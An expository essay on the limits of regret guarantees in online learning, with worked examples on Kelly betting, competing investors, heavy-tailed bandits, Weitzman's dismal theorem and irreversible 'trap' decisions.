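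Now suppose someone has to bet on every event. A bet that it will happen wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet that it won't happen wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. A person who trusts the constant forecast of 0.5 always bets that the event will happen and wins 400 overall. A person who trusts the more accurate forecaster wins only 300. Compared with always betting that the event will happen, this person does 180 worse on the 100 events the forecaster misses and only 80 better on the 400 it correctly forecasts won't happen.

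Log loss would expose this forecaster at once, because it gives an infinite penalty to a wrong forecast made with certainty. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no bounded proper score avoids the problem, because a forecaster can have low regret under one such score and high regret under another. They instead measure the largest regret under any bounded proper score, which they call U-calibration error, and give an algorithm that keeps it to the order of √T. Everyone who acts on the algorithm's forecasts then has average regret that approaches zero, whatever decision they face. The forecaster no longer needs to know what the forecasts are for, but the guarantee assumes that each person's gains and losses lie between −1 and 1, so the stakes must still be bounded.

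### The device and the exponential limit

It helps if the person who acts on the belief knows the stakes. Suppose the engineer's probability comes from a Bayesian mixture that gives a prior weight of 1/1,000 to the hypothesis that the device will certainly fail, and the rest to hypotheses on which it will certainly work. When the device fails, the engineer's log regret against the pessimistic hypothesis is 6.9 nats, which is exactly the most the mixture's guarantee allows, so the guarantee holds.

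The expected loss from running the device is pL − (1 − p)g. This is negative only if

L < g(1/p − 1),

which for p = 0.001 means L < 999g. If a working device earns £100, the engineer runs it only when a failure would cost less than £99,900, and so cannot lose more than that. Writing c from now on for the engineer's log regret, we have c = −ln p and 1/p = e^c. In a single decision the harm is therefore always less than

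g(e^c − 1).

| Log regret (nats) | Probability given to failure | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.11g |
| 0.69 | 0.5 | g |
| 2.3 | 0.1 | 9g |
| 6.9 | 0.001 | 999g |
| 13.8 | 0.000001 | 999,999g |

So a limit on belief regret does imply a finite limit on harm here, but the limit on harm grows exponentially with the limit on regret. When regret is small, the harm is at most roughly proportional to it. Once regret is above a few nats, each further 2.3 nats multiplies the maximum harm by about ten. A learning theorist may regard guarantees of 7 and 14 nats as much the same, since both are constants, but the second allows about a thousand times more harm.

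The same limit applies to a long series of decisions if some hypothesis predicted every outcome with certainty and c is the total regret against it. Two failures that each add 3.45 nats of regret allow a total harm of about 61g, while one failure that adds 6.9 nats allows 999g. The worst case is a believer who has almost no regret for years and then adds nearly all of it in one decision.

The limit on harm holds only if the engineer knows L. Suppose the engineer believes a failure would cost £50,000, but it actually destroys a plant worth £50 million. The engineer runs the device, and the harm is 500,000g instead of less than 999g, although the log regret is still 6.9 nats. The gain g must also be capped, because the limit on harm is a multiple of it. With £1 million to gain, a rational engineer would accept a possible loss of up to £999 million.

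The pessimistic hypothesis must also have some weight in the prior. If its weight is zero and every other hypothesis implies that the device will work, then p is zero and the engineer will run the device however large L is. The mixture's guarantee doesn't help, since it covers only hypotheses with positive prior weight.

Less obviously, the best hypothesis must also have been certain of the failure. The limit on harm depends on the engineer's log loss, which equals regret only when the best hypothesis has a log loss of zero. If the best hypothesis gave the failure a probability of 0.01 and the engineer gave it 0.001, the engineer's regret is only 2.3 nats, but the engineer would still have risked up to 999g.

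With repeated decisions, this can make harm very large compared with regret. Suppose devices fail twice in every 1,000 runs, the engineer always predicts one failure per 1,000, and a failure costs 900g. The engineer keeps running them, at an average loss of 0.8g a run. After 1,000 runs, the expected log regret against the correct probability is 0.39 nats, while the expected loss is about 802g. If the exponential formula applied, a regret of 0.39 nats would limit the harm to about 0.5g.

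Even when all the conditions hold, this protection has a drawback, because a large enough L always rules out action. If the loss from a failure would be a trillion times the gain, the engineer will not run the device unless the probability of failure is below about one in a trillion. Steinhardt's slightly longer programs cause the same trouble here, since a short account of how the device might cause a disaster can have enough prior weight to stop the engineer from running it. Decision theorists disagree about whether tiny probabilities of huge losses should have this much influence.

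### Regret as lost wealth

In the device example, the size of the loss did not depend on the engineer's beliefs. It does for a gambler who chooses how much to stake on each outcome, and in that case log regret measures the harm exactly.

Suppose a gambler divides all of their wealth among the possible outcomes in each round, in proportion to the probabilities they assign. The money on the actual outcome pays out at the quoted odds, and the rest is lost. The odds are fair in the sense that the bookmaker takes no cut, so by spreading a stake over all the outcomes in the right proportions the gambler can always get it back. Each round then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

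(probability given to the actual outcome) × (payout per pound staked).

An expert who bets in the same way receives the same payout per pound, so the payouts cancel when we compare the two. If both start with the same amount, then after any number of rounds

gambler's wealth ÷ expert's wealth = e^(−regret),

where regret is the difference between their total log losses.

This way of betting is the Kelly rule, and it maximises the expected growth rate of wealth. Suppose a correct call on a coin toss returns two pounds for every pound staked, and the gambler gives heads a probability of 0.6. Under the rule, the gambler puts 60 per cent of their wealth on heads and 40 per cent on tails, which multiplies wealth by 1.2 after heads and 0.8 after tails. Putting everything on heads has a higher expected return on a single toss, 20 per cent instead of 4, but the first tail leaves the gambler with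 nothing.

Bounded regret and vanishing average regret differ greatly here. The table shows the gambler's wealth as a fraction of the best expert's under three levels of regret.

| Total regret (nats) | After 100 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| ½ ln T | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |
| √T | 1/22,000 | less than 1/10⁴³ | less than 1/10⁴³⁴ |

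All three gamblers count as "no-regret" learners. After 10,000 rounds the third has an average regret of 0.01 nats a round, but has almost no wealth compared with the expert. The gambler with a regret of ½ ln T is better off than the one with constant regret until the millionth round, but their wealth as a fraction of the expert's then keeps falling towards zero.

Regret of this size arises in ordinary problems. Wu and colleagues report that for a broad class of sources with m outcomes, the regret from not knowing the source grows as ((m − 1)/2) ln T. This is ½ ln T with two outcomes and 4.5 ln T with ten. With ten outcomes, after 10,000 rounds the gambler has 10⁻¹⁸ of the wealth of someone who knew the best fixed probabilities from the start.

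Even constant regret can allow a large loss. If the gambler and the expert both start with £10,000 and the expert breaks even, a regret of 6.9 nats leaves the gambler with £10. If the expert loses money, the gambler may have even less. But a gambler can lose no more than the whole stake, while the harm from running a device that can injure other people has no such limit.

### Bayesian and no-regret investors

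*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) extends this relationship to a market where investors who learn in different ways compete. In each round one of several states occurs, with fixed probabilities that don't depend on earlier rounds. Each state has an asset that pays 1 if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. Each investor divides all of their wealth among these assets. An asset's price is the average share of wealth that investors put into it, weighted by each investor's wealth. Investors ignore their own effect on prices.

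Each round multiplies an investor's wealth by the share they put into the asset that pays, divided by that asset's price. As in the betting example, the price cancels when we compare two investors. We measure each investor's regret against the best fixed division of wealth in hindsight. If the two start with equal wealth, then after any number of rounds the logarithm of the ratio between their fortunes is the difference between their regrets.

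Easley and colleagues say that an investor *survives* if their share of total wealth stays above some positive level in the long run, and *vanishes* if it tends to zero. They prove that an investor survives only if their regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a constant. An investor with a regret of ln T therefore vanishes when competing with one whose regret is ½ ln T, because the first investor's wealth relative to the second's shrinks as 1/√T. Learning theorists often ignore constant factors like this ½, but here it determines which investor survives.

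Even an investor who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because the best division in hindsight also fits chance variation in the outcomes. With k states, this investor's expected regret approaches (k − 1)/2 nats, or half a nat when there are two states. A Bayesian who considers a finite list of models, one of them correct, does almost as well. The Bayesian's wealth is the weighted average of what each model would have earned, so with three equally weighted models it is always at least a third of what the correct model would have earned from the same starting wealth. The mixture guarantee therefore limits the Bayesian's extra regret to ln 3, or about 1.1 nats.

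So low regret doesn't ensure survival. Standard algorithms for this problem have regret that grows as ln T, which learning theorists regard as excellent. But a learner whose regret does grow at that rate vanishes if even one competitor is a Bayesian whose finite list of models includes the correct one. A Bayesian who spreads their prior over a continuous range of models also vanishes against such a competitor, because their regret grows logarithmically too.

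Investors also have to put some of their wealth into the asset that pays off in each state. If a state occurs and an investor holds none of its asset, the investor loses everything and cannot recover. Easley and colleagues exclude such investors by requiring every strategy to put at least a small fixed share into each asset, which they regard as basic to robustness under uncertainty.

### How a Bayesian investor fails

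Bayesian investors succeed because their list of models includes the correct one. If it is missing, they become ever more certain of whichever listed model is closest to the truth, and their regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Any no-regret learner will then drive them out of the market.

Easley and colleagues simulate a case with two states whose true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The closest model on the Bayesian's list gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Investing by that model reduces expected log wealth by 0.028 nats a round compared with knowing the true probabilities. After 1,000 rounds the expected difference is 28 nats, which corresponds to having less than a trillionth of the informed investor's wealth. The mixture's guarantee still holds, but it bounds the Bayesian's regret only against models on the list, and a competitor can use one that isn't.

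An approximately correct Bayesian can look successful for a long time before it fails, and how long depends on the competition. In the simulation, the Bayesian competed against a no-regret learner that had the correct model among its options but took time to find it. Over the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian still had half the wealth about half of the time. Over the second half of a million-round run, the other learner had nearly all of it nearly all the time. If the Bayesian's best model gets some probability wrong by ε, Easley and colleagues estimate that the Bayesian keeps a substantial share of the market for on the order of 1/ε² rounds against a competitor with constant regret, and 1/ε⁴ against one with regret of √T. Leaving constants aside, an error of one percentage point gives the Bayesian 10,000 rounds in the first case and 100 million in the second.

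Small mistakes in updating can also make regret grow in proportion to time. Easley and colleagues prove this for a Bayesian who has the correct model but gives each new observation slightly too much or too little weight, at random, with errors that average zero. In each round, the error multiplies the evidence gathered so far by either 1 − η or 1 + η, where η is the size of the error. One error of each kind multiplies it by 1 − η², which is less than 1, so old evidence gradually loses weight and the Bayesian's beliefs never settle. The theorem doesn't give the rate at which regret grows, which could be very low. With errors of 1 per cent, evidence loses half its weight only about every 14,000 rounds, so the Bayesian will usually be almost certain of the correct model.

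A change in the world is a more serious problem. Suppose a Bayesian considers two models, one giving the two states probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other 0.3 and 0.7. The first is correct for 1,000 rounds, then the second is. By the time of the change, the Bayesian has typically accumulated 339 nats of evidence for the first model and needs about 1,000 more rounds to undo it. Over those rounds, the Bayesian loses roughly 339 nats compared with an investor who switched immediately. Regret against either fixed model is still at most 0.69 nats, but only because both did badly over the whole period.

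Easley and colleagues suggest a simple repair. After the usual update in round t, the investor adds 1/t² to the weight of every model and rescales the weights to add up to 1. By round 1,000, no model's weight can fall much below one in a million. The Bayesian in the example can now overcome that deficit, equivalent to 13.8 nats of evidence, in about 40 rounds. With high probability, regret stays bounded if the world never changes. If it changes a fixed number of times among models on the list, regret grows only logarithmically, even compared with an investor who knew the dates of the changes in advance.

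To handle a list that lacks the correct model, they propose that the investor follow the Bayesian strategy while running a no-regret algorithm alongside it, and switch permanently to the algorithm if the Bayesian strategy falls too far behind. The threshold for switching is high enough that an investor with a correct list will rarely switch by mistake, so expected regret stays constant in that case. Worst-case regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

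That worst case is a weak guarantee for an investor whose losses compound. With three equally weighted models, a minimum share of a tenth in each asset and a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the rule's threshold at the end is about 1,760 nats. The Bayesian who loses 0.028 nats a round would be about 280 nats behind by then. They would have lost almost all their relative wealth, but the rule would not have triggered.

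These results depend on investment returns compounding. Easley and colleagues point out that when people earn a separate payoff each period, as sellers and bidders in auctions often do, a slow learner can keep making money without being driven out. The baker's regret, for example, totals £3,400 over 1,000 days and doesn't reduce the number of loaves the baker can make tomorrow. If the baker had to buy each day's flour out of the previous day's takings, early losses could mean smaller batches, and the losses from learning slowly could grow with time.

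## Losses with no ceiling and losses with heavy tails

The baker's limit of about £3,400 depends on the ceiling B of £100 a day. If a contaminated batch could poison the town at a cost of £10 million, the limit would rise to £340 million, and if nobody can name a ceiling, the theorem gives no limit.

### Why every guarantee depends on the range

No cleverer method can avoid this dependence, and one round is enough to prove it. Suppose there are two options. A fair coin decides which of them costs L, and the other costs nothing. The learner can't see the coin and picks the first option with some probability q. The expected loss is then

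q × L/2 + (1 − q) × L/2 = L/2.

In hindsight the better option had zero loss, so expected regret is L/2 whatever q is. This is an average over the two places where the loss could fall, so expected regret is at least L/2 for at least one of them. No method can therefore guarantee expected regret of at most R if the loss can exceed 2R.

Experience doesn't help the learner. If the coin toss comes in round 1,000, after 999 rounds in which neither option caused a loss, the two options have identical records and the calculation is the same. Dividing a stake equally between them doesn't help either, since it only replaces an even chance of losing L with a certain loss of L/2. But the proof assumes that the learner must pick one of the options, and a learner who may decline to act is in a better position.

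*Online Learning in Case of Unbounded Losses Using Follow the Perturbed Leader* (V’yugin, 2011) extends the argument to a game of any length. In each round, an adversary puts the loss on whichever of two options the learner is more likely to choose. If the adversary also makes each loss 40 times as large as all earlier losses combined, the learner's expected regret is always at least 45 per cent of the sum of all losses so far.

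### Methods that need no ceiling in advance

A learner doesn't need to know a ceiling on losses in advance if the guarantee may depend on the losses that actually occur. The Hedge proof used the range from 0 to 1 only to show that the gap between the learner's expected loss and −(1/η) ln(weighted average of exp(−η × loss)) is at most η/8 a round. AdaHedge, an algorithm by de Rooij and colleagues, measures this gap instead of assuming a limit on it, and sets η to ln N divided by the sum of all the gaps so far. The sum starts at zero, so the learner copies the leader at first. As the gaps accumulate, η falls and the learner spreads its trust over more experts.

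If every loss becomes 1,000 times larger, the gaps also become 1,000 times larger and η becomes 1,000 times smaller. The weights depend only on η times the losses, so they stay the same. AdaHedge therefore makes the same choices whether the losses are in pence or in millions of pounds. Its regret still becomes 1,000 times larger, so any guarantee for a "scale-free" method like this one has to grow in proportion to the losses.

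The formulas also depend on the range of the losses. De Rooij and colleagues quote a guarantee for a closely related method by Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz that includes the term 39σ ln N, where σ is the range of the losses observed and N is the number of experts. With ten experts, this term is about 90σ. AdaHedge halves the main term of the guarantee but doesn't remove σ. If losses range from zero to £1 for 999 rounds, the term is about £90. If round 1,000 brings a loss of £1 million, it rises to about £90 million. The theorem still holds, but nobody could have known in round 999 how large the bound would become.

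V'yugin compares regret with the volume of the game, his term for the sum of the largest loss in each round. The learner subtracts a random amount, which grows with the volume, from each expert's total past loss and follows the expert with the lowest result. Regret then becomes a vanishing share of the volume, provided that each new round accounts for a smaller and smaller share of it. This condition allows losses to grow steadily but not to keep doubling, because the latest round would then always account for about half of the volume. The learner must also know in advance how fast each round's share shrinks, so the method still needs a limit on losses, though one relative to the volume rather than a fixed amount.

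A guarantee of this kind can be hard to interpret because the limit on regret can shrink as a share of the volume while growing per round. Suppose there are ten experts and the largest loss is 1 in the first round, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on. Between 1,000 rounds and a million, V'yugin's limit falls from about 31 per cent of the volume to about 1 per cent, but the limit per round rises from about 150 to about 4,800.

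The ordinary standard, that regret per round tends to zero, requires a stricter condition. In *Hannan Consistency in On-Line Learning in Case of Unbounded Losses*, Allenberg, Auer and colleagues (2006) prove that a learner can meet this standard if the experts' average squared loss grows slowly enough. As V'yugin reports the result, that average must grow more slowly than the number of rounds. A largest loss of t^0.25 in round t satisfies this condition, but t^0.6 does not.

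A learner can get a better guarantee if it knows which experts are dangerous. Mhammedi (2021), in *Adaptivity in Online and Statistical Learning*, describes methods whose regret against each expert scales with that expert's own range of losses. Suppose one expert's advice can cost at most £1 and another's can cost £1 million. The learner can then stay within a modest multiple of £1 of the cautious expert, roughly by giving the other about a millionth of the weight at first. For the baker, this would be a much better guarantee than £340 million. But the learner has to be told which expert is dangerous, because otherwise the L/2 argument still applies. Mhammedi also notes that many online algorithms need a limit on how steeply losses can change, and may fail if the limit they are given is too low.

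### Heavy tails

A learner may not need losses to have a ceiling. Human heights have no exact maximum, but extreme heights are too unlikely to affect the average much. Losses cause trouble when their extreme values are likely enough to distort averages.

One can measure this by checking which moments are finite. The moment of order p is the average of the loss raised to the power p, so the moment of order 1 is the ordinary average, and the variance is finite only if the moment of order 2 is. An example is the Pareto distribution, which economists often use to model large fortunes. Its smallest value is 1, and the chance of a loss above x is x^(−a), where a is a positive number called the tail exponent. Its moment of order p is a/(a − p) if p is less than a, and infinite otherwise.

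| Tail exponent a | Average loss | Variance | Chance of a loss above 1,000 | Typical largest loss in a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 in a billion | 100 |
| 1.5 | 3 | infinite | 1 in 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.25 | 5 | infinite | 1 in 5,600 | 63,000 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Most research on learning from such losses concerns bandit problems, in which the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. Each option's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and regret compares the average loss of the options chosen with that of the best one. Hedge works without this assumption about the losses, so a philosopher who values regret guarantees because they require no assumptions about the future must accept some to remove the ceiling on losses.

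### Truncated means and medians of means

A common method for bandit problems adjusts each option's average loss so far in the option's favour, to the best value still plausible given its record, and chooses the option with the best adjusted average. The margin of adjustment shrinks as the learner tries the option more often. With heavy tails, the ordinary average is a poor guide because one extreme loss can dominate it. To keep the risk of error to 1 in 10,000, a margin of about 4 standard deviations divided by √n is enough for bell-shaped losses, where n is the number of observations. If the variance is only known to be finite, the usual argument, Chebyshev's inequality, gives a margin of about 100 standard deviations divided by √n.

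*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) replaces the ordinary average with estimates that are less sensitive to extreme values. One such estimate, the truncated mean, counts any observation above a threshold as zero. The threshold rises as observations accumulate, so the learner ignores less of the distribution over time. If the second moment is at most 1 and the risk of error is 1 in 1,000, the threshold is about 4 for the hundredth observation and 38 for the ten-thousandth.

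Another estimate, the median of means, divides the observations into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Suppose eight losses are 1 and the ninth is 1,000. The ordinary average is 112. In three groups of three, the averages are 1, 1 and 334, so the median of means is 1. The number of groups depends on the desired confidence, so more data makes each group larger. An extreme loss that recurs often enough will therefore eventually appear in most groups.

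With these estimates, Bubeck and colleagues prove that a finite variance is enough for regret of the same order as with bounded losses. The bounded-regret principle therefore doesn't strictly need a ceiling on losses. Even when the variance is infinite, average regret can still approach zero if the moment of order 1 + ε is finite for some ε between 0 and 1. In the worst case, regret then grows as T^(1/(1+ε)), up to logarithmic factors, and no method can achieve a lower order.

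The table shows what this means in practice, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| ε | Worst-case regret after a million rounds | Rounds until regret per round falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.25 | 63,000 | 10 billion |
| 0.1 | 285,000 | 10²² |

In the last row, average regret still tends to zero, but at one round a second it would take far longer than the age of the universe to fall to 0.01. The figure of 63,000 for ε = 0.25 is also the typical largest loss in a million draws from a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.25, because both are T^(1/1.25). When the variance is infinite, worst-case regret is again about as large as one extreme loss, as it was in the L/2 proof.

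The pairs of options that Bubeck and colleagues use to prove the lower limit show why learning becomes so slow. Their proof uses rewards, but it works the same way for losses. For ε = 1, one option might lose 10 once in 100 rounds and the other once in 200. For ε = 0.25, one option would lose 10,000 once in 100,000 rounds and the other once in 200,000. The average losses per round are 0.1 and 0.05 in both pairs, but telling the second pair apart takes about 1,000 times as many rounds because so few of them have a loss.

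The margin also leads the learner to try risky options. Suppose a safe option gives a loss of 0.5 every round, while a risky one usually gives no loss but gives a loss of a million once in a million rounds. The risky option has an average loss of 1, so the safe one is better. After 100,000 tries, however, the risky option has probably never produced a loss. A learner who is optimistic about uncertain options will keep choosing it, and will need millions of tries to find out that it is worse. By then the disaster has probably happened several times. The theorem counts each disaster as a loss of a million and assumes that the learner can continue to the next round.

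### Knowing the size of the moment

For their main guarantee, Bubeck and colleagues assume that the learner knows an upper limit u on the moment of order 1 + ε. Agrawal, Juneja and Koolen (2021), in *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, make the same assumption for an algorithm whose regret exactly matches the best possible in its leading term. The limit u replaces the ceiling B and can be just as hard to find.

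Observation alone can't establish a limit on u. Adding a one-in-a-billion chance of a loss of 10¹⁸ to any distribution of losses makes its second moment at least 10²⁷, but a learner who watches a million rounds has a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing no difference. A limit on u is therefore a claim about losses that nobody has observed, and it needs other support, such as a physical theory of how the losses arise.

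More recent work tries to reduce what the learner must know. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) gives a regret bound for AdaR-ETC, an algorithm that uses the median of means and adapts to u without being given it. As with AdaHedge, the bound still depends on the scale of the losses, even though the learner doesn't need to know that scale. If every loss becomes 1,000 times larger, so do the differences between the options' average losses, and no method can have the same regret bound in both cases.

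### Regret that is itself heavy-tailed

Even when individual losses have light tails, regret can be enormous in rare runs. Guarantees for bandit problems usually don't rule this out, because they limit *expected* regret, which is an average over all the ways the game could go.

Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study algorithms whose expected regret grows as slowly as possible, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. For many reward distributions, including bell-shaped ones, they prove that the chance of a regret above x is roughly 1/x, for x up to a fixed fraction of T. The approximation holds on a logarithmic scale, so constants and smaller factors may differ. This is the tail of a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, cut off because regret can't grow faster than the number of rounds. The tail appears in every problem of the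 type they consider, not only the hardest ones.

Suppose a doctor chooses between two drugs for a million patients, each patient's result varies with a standard deviation of 1, and one drug is better by 0.5 on average. With a good algorithm, the doctor's regret will typically be about 55. But there is a chance on the order of 1 in 250,000 that the doctor will give the worse drug to at least half of the patients, with a regret of at least 250,000. This adds only about 1 to expected regret. If a very bad run matters more than in proportion to its size, expected regret is the wrong thing to minimise. Fan and Glynn show that the average *squared* regret grows roughly at least as fast as T, the number of patients, although expected regret grows only as ln T.

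Fan and Glynn also explain how such runs happen. Over T rounds, an efficient algorithm tries an option that looks inferior only about ln T times, up to a constant. If the better drug happens to do badly with its first few patients, the doctor rarely prescribes it again and so has little chance to correct the mistake. About ln T misleading results are enough to sustain the mistake, and the chance of getting them is a power of 1/T. With a million patients, ln T is about 14. If each result had a 37 per cent chance of being misleading, 14 in a row would have a chance of about 1 in a million. The opposite mistake, overrating the worse drug, corrects itself because the doctor keeps prescribing that drug. It would persist only if a large share of the million patients had misleading results, and the chance of that is negligible.

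These algorithms are also sensitive to wrong assumptions. If the better option's results vary more than the algorithm assumes, its expected regret can grow as a power of T, or almost in proportion to T if the error is large enough. Results that are correlated over time can cause the same problem. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) examines regret tails for more general rewards.

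The learner can reduce this risk by exploring more. Fan and Glynn show that if the learner explores 1 + b times as much, the chance of a regret above x falls to roughly x^(−(1+b)). Doubling the exploration would about double the doctor's typical regret, from 55 to 110, but reduce the chance of a regret above 250,000 from about 1 in 250,000 to about 1 in 60 billion.

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) prove in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* that an algorithm can't have both logarithmic expected regret in each fixed problem and an exponentially small chance of regret proportional to T. If the logarithmic rate is replaced by a worst-case expected regret of about √T, the chance of regret proportional to T can fall as fast as exp(−c√T), for some positive c. Their algorithm explores more at the beginning and less towards the end than standard methods do.

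*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) works out the full trade-off between expected regret and the chance of a much larger regret. If the learner knows the number of rounds, T, and accepts expected regret of order T^β in a fixed problem, the best achievable chance of a much larger regret is about exp(−T^β), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a million rounds and β = 0.25, expected regret is of the order of 32 and the chance of a very bad run is about 1 in 10¹⁴. With β = 0.5, expected regret rises to about 1,000 and the chance becomes negligible.

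This protection doesn't extend to heavy-tailed losses, though. The rewards in these papers have light tails, and regret counts only differences between the options' averages. Suppose two reactor designs have Pareto losses with averages of 3 and 4. A learner who chooses the better design in all of a million rounds has zero regret by this measure, but the largest loss in a single round will typically be about 10,000. A learner can therefore have light-tailed regret and still be exposed to every extreme loss that the best option produces.

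### Infinite averages

As ε approaches zero, worst-case regret of T^(1/(1+ε)) approaches T, and learning no longer reduces average regret. Beyond that point, the expected value itself may be infinite. An early example is the St Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2^k pounds if this takes k tosses. The chance of this is 1 in 2^k, so each possible k adds £1 to the expected payment, which is infinite because k has no upper limit.

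If the player has to pay the money instead of receiving it, the expected loss is infinite. The player's average loss per game is typically around £10 after 1,000 games and £20 after a million, and it keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of games.

Expected regret then has no meaning. Suppose one option costs an amount set by the St Petersburg game and another always costs £1 more. The cheaper option is obviously better, but both have infinite expected losses, and the difference between two infinities is undefined. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* cites problems like this one as its reason for requiring bounded losses. In a real game, the loser can pay only so much. If the limit is about a trillion pounds (2⁴⁰), the expected loss is only £41. Some decision theorists also put a limit on utility.

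Statisticians can still estimate the centre of a distribution that has no average. *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) proposes a mean of medians, which works for payoffs so heavy-tailed that the truncated mean and the median of means fail. But the centre may be the wrong thing to estimate. A Pareto loss with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of 1 has a median of 2. The median would still be 2 if every loss above it became a million times larger, even though anyone who pays for or suffers those losses would be much worse off.

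### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known argument that infinite averages matter for policy is the dismal theorem, which the economist Martin Weitzman published in a 2009 article on catastrophic climate change. He asked how much people today should give up to provide one more unit of consumption in an uncertain future. In the standard model he used, an extra unit is worth more to people who have less. If consumption falls to a fraction C of today's level, the value of an extra unit rises to C^(−η) times what it is today, where η now stands for risk aversion instead of a learning rate. With η = 2, an extra pound is worth four times as much when consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to a hundredth.

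Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution. If its spread is known, very large falls are so unlikely that the expected value of the extra unit is finite. But if people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, their uncertainty about it turns the forecast into a Student-t distribution, which has a heavier tail. The probability of a fall then shrinks only as a power of the logarithm of its size, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially with that logarithm. The growth eventually outpaces the decline, so the expected value is infinite, and the model implies that people should give up almost everything they have to insure the future.

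The table illustrates this for η = 2. In the heavy-tailed case, the chance that the natural logarithm of consumption falls by more than y is 1/y³, which is close to the tail of a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. The last two columns show the chance of a fall of at least y, multiplied by the value of an extra unit of consumption after a fall of y.

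| Consumption falls to | Chance, heavy tail | Value of an extra unit | Product, heavy tail | Product, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1 in 98 | 10⁴ | 102 | 0.02 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 781 | 10⁸ | 128,000 | 10⁻¹² |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1 in 2,637 | 10¹² | 379 million | 10⁻³¹ |

A regret guarantee for beliefs gives almost no help in choosing between the two kinds of forecast. Suppose the bell curve is correct, and a second forecaster uses a Student-t distribution with 100 degrees of freedom. Over 1,000 observations, the second forecaster's expected log regret is only about 0.2 nats, but the expected value of the extra unit is about 7.4 under the bell curve and infinite under the Student-t. In the earlier device example, an engineer who knew the stakes could turn a limit on log regret into a limit on harm. That doesn't work here because the stakes have no limit, and one forecast can give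 a finite expected value while another gives an infinite one, even if their log losses differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

William Nordhaus, an economist known for his models of climate policy, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, also in 2009. He accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The tail must be heavy enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus found the second condition implausible because it implies that society should pay almost any price to remove a tiny chance of ruin. The same would apply to a killer asteroid, however unlikely, and people don't behave as if they would pay unlimited amounts to prevent one.

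The example with 100 degrees of freedom supports him. At first, the product of chance and value shrinks as the falls get larger, as it does for the bell curve. It exceeds 1 again only when consumption drops below about one part in 10⁵⁶ of today's level. If the world economy produces $100 trillion a year, that is about 10⁻⁴² dollars, and no economy could be that small. An infinite expectation that depends on such outcomes is a poor reason to spend money.

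With three degrees of freedom, the objection is much weaker, because the product is already large when consumption falls to a hundredth of today's level. Weitzman himself had put a floor under consumption, related to the value people place on survival, which keeps the result finite for any given floor. He argued that the result then depends mainly on where the floor is. In the table, lowering the floor from a hundredth of today's consumption to a ten-thousandth multiplies the product by more than 1,000, and nobody has observed a modern economy at either level.

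## Mistakes that cannot be undone

A regret guarantee can fail even when the loss in each round is at most 1, if one mistake makes every later round bad. Learning theorists call this a trap, a situation that the learner can't leave and in which good results are no longer attainable.

### The two doors

Suppose a learner has to go through one of two doors and then spend T rounds in the room behind it, with no way out. The good room gives a loss of 0 in every round, and the bad room gives a loss of 1. In world A the left door leads to the good room, and in world B the right door does. The two worlds look the same from outside the rooms.

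All a policy can do is choose the left door with some probability q. In either world the best policy has a total loss of zero, so the learner's expected regret is

(1 − q)T in world A and qT in world B.

These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Tossing a coin gives exactly T/2 in both worlds, and no policy has a better guarantee.

The L/2 argument for unbounded losses applies here with T in place of L, but a ceiling on each round's loss no longer helps. With two options and 1,000 rounds, Hedge's regret limit is about 19, whereas regret in the two-door problem is at least 500 in one of the worlds. Average regret there stays at half a point per round however long the game lasts.

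*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a version in which the rooms are Heaven and Hell and the learner discounts future losses. Discounting them less usually makes learning easier, because a longer future leaves more time to make up for losses from early experiments. In this version, a longer future only increases the loss from choosing the wrong door.

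Partial information about the doors may not be enough either. If a sign outside is right 99 per cent of the time, a learner who follows it has an expected regret of 0.01T, which still grows in proportion to T. For regret to grow more slowly than T, the chance of a mistake has to shrink as T grows. Suppose the learner can stay outside at a loss of 1 a round and read a new, independent sign each time, and each sign is right 90 per cent of the time. If a million rounds in the room follow, reading 27 signs and going with the majority keeps expected regret to about 27, nearly all of it from waiting outside. So the guarantee fails when the learner can't find out enough about a trap before risking it.

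### External regret and policy regret

External regret, the usual measure, does not count the mistake. Suppose the learner keeps choosing left or right in every round inside the room, although the choice no longer matters. External regret compares the learner's loss with what other actions would have lost on the rounds it actually faced. In the bad room every action loses 1, so no alternative would have done better. Policy regret compares the learner with a learner that followed another policy from the start and is now in the good room.

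| Rounds in the bad room | External regret | Hedge limit, two options | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5.9 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 59 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 589 | 1,000,000 |

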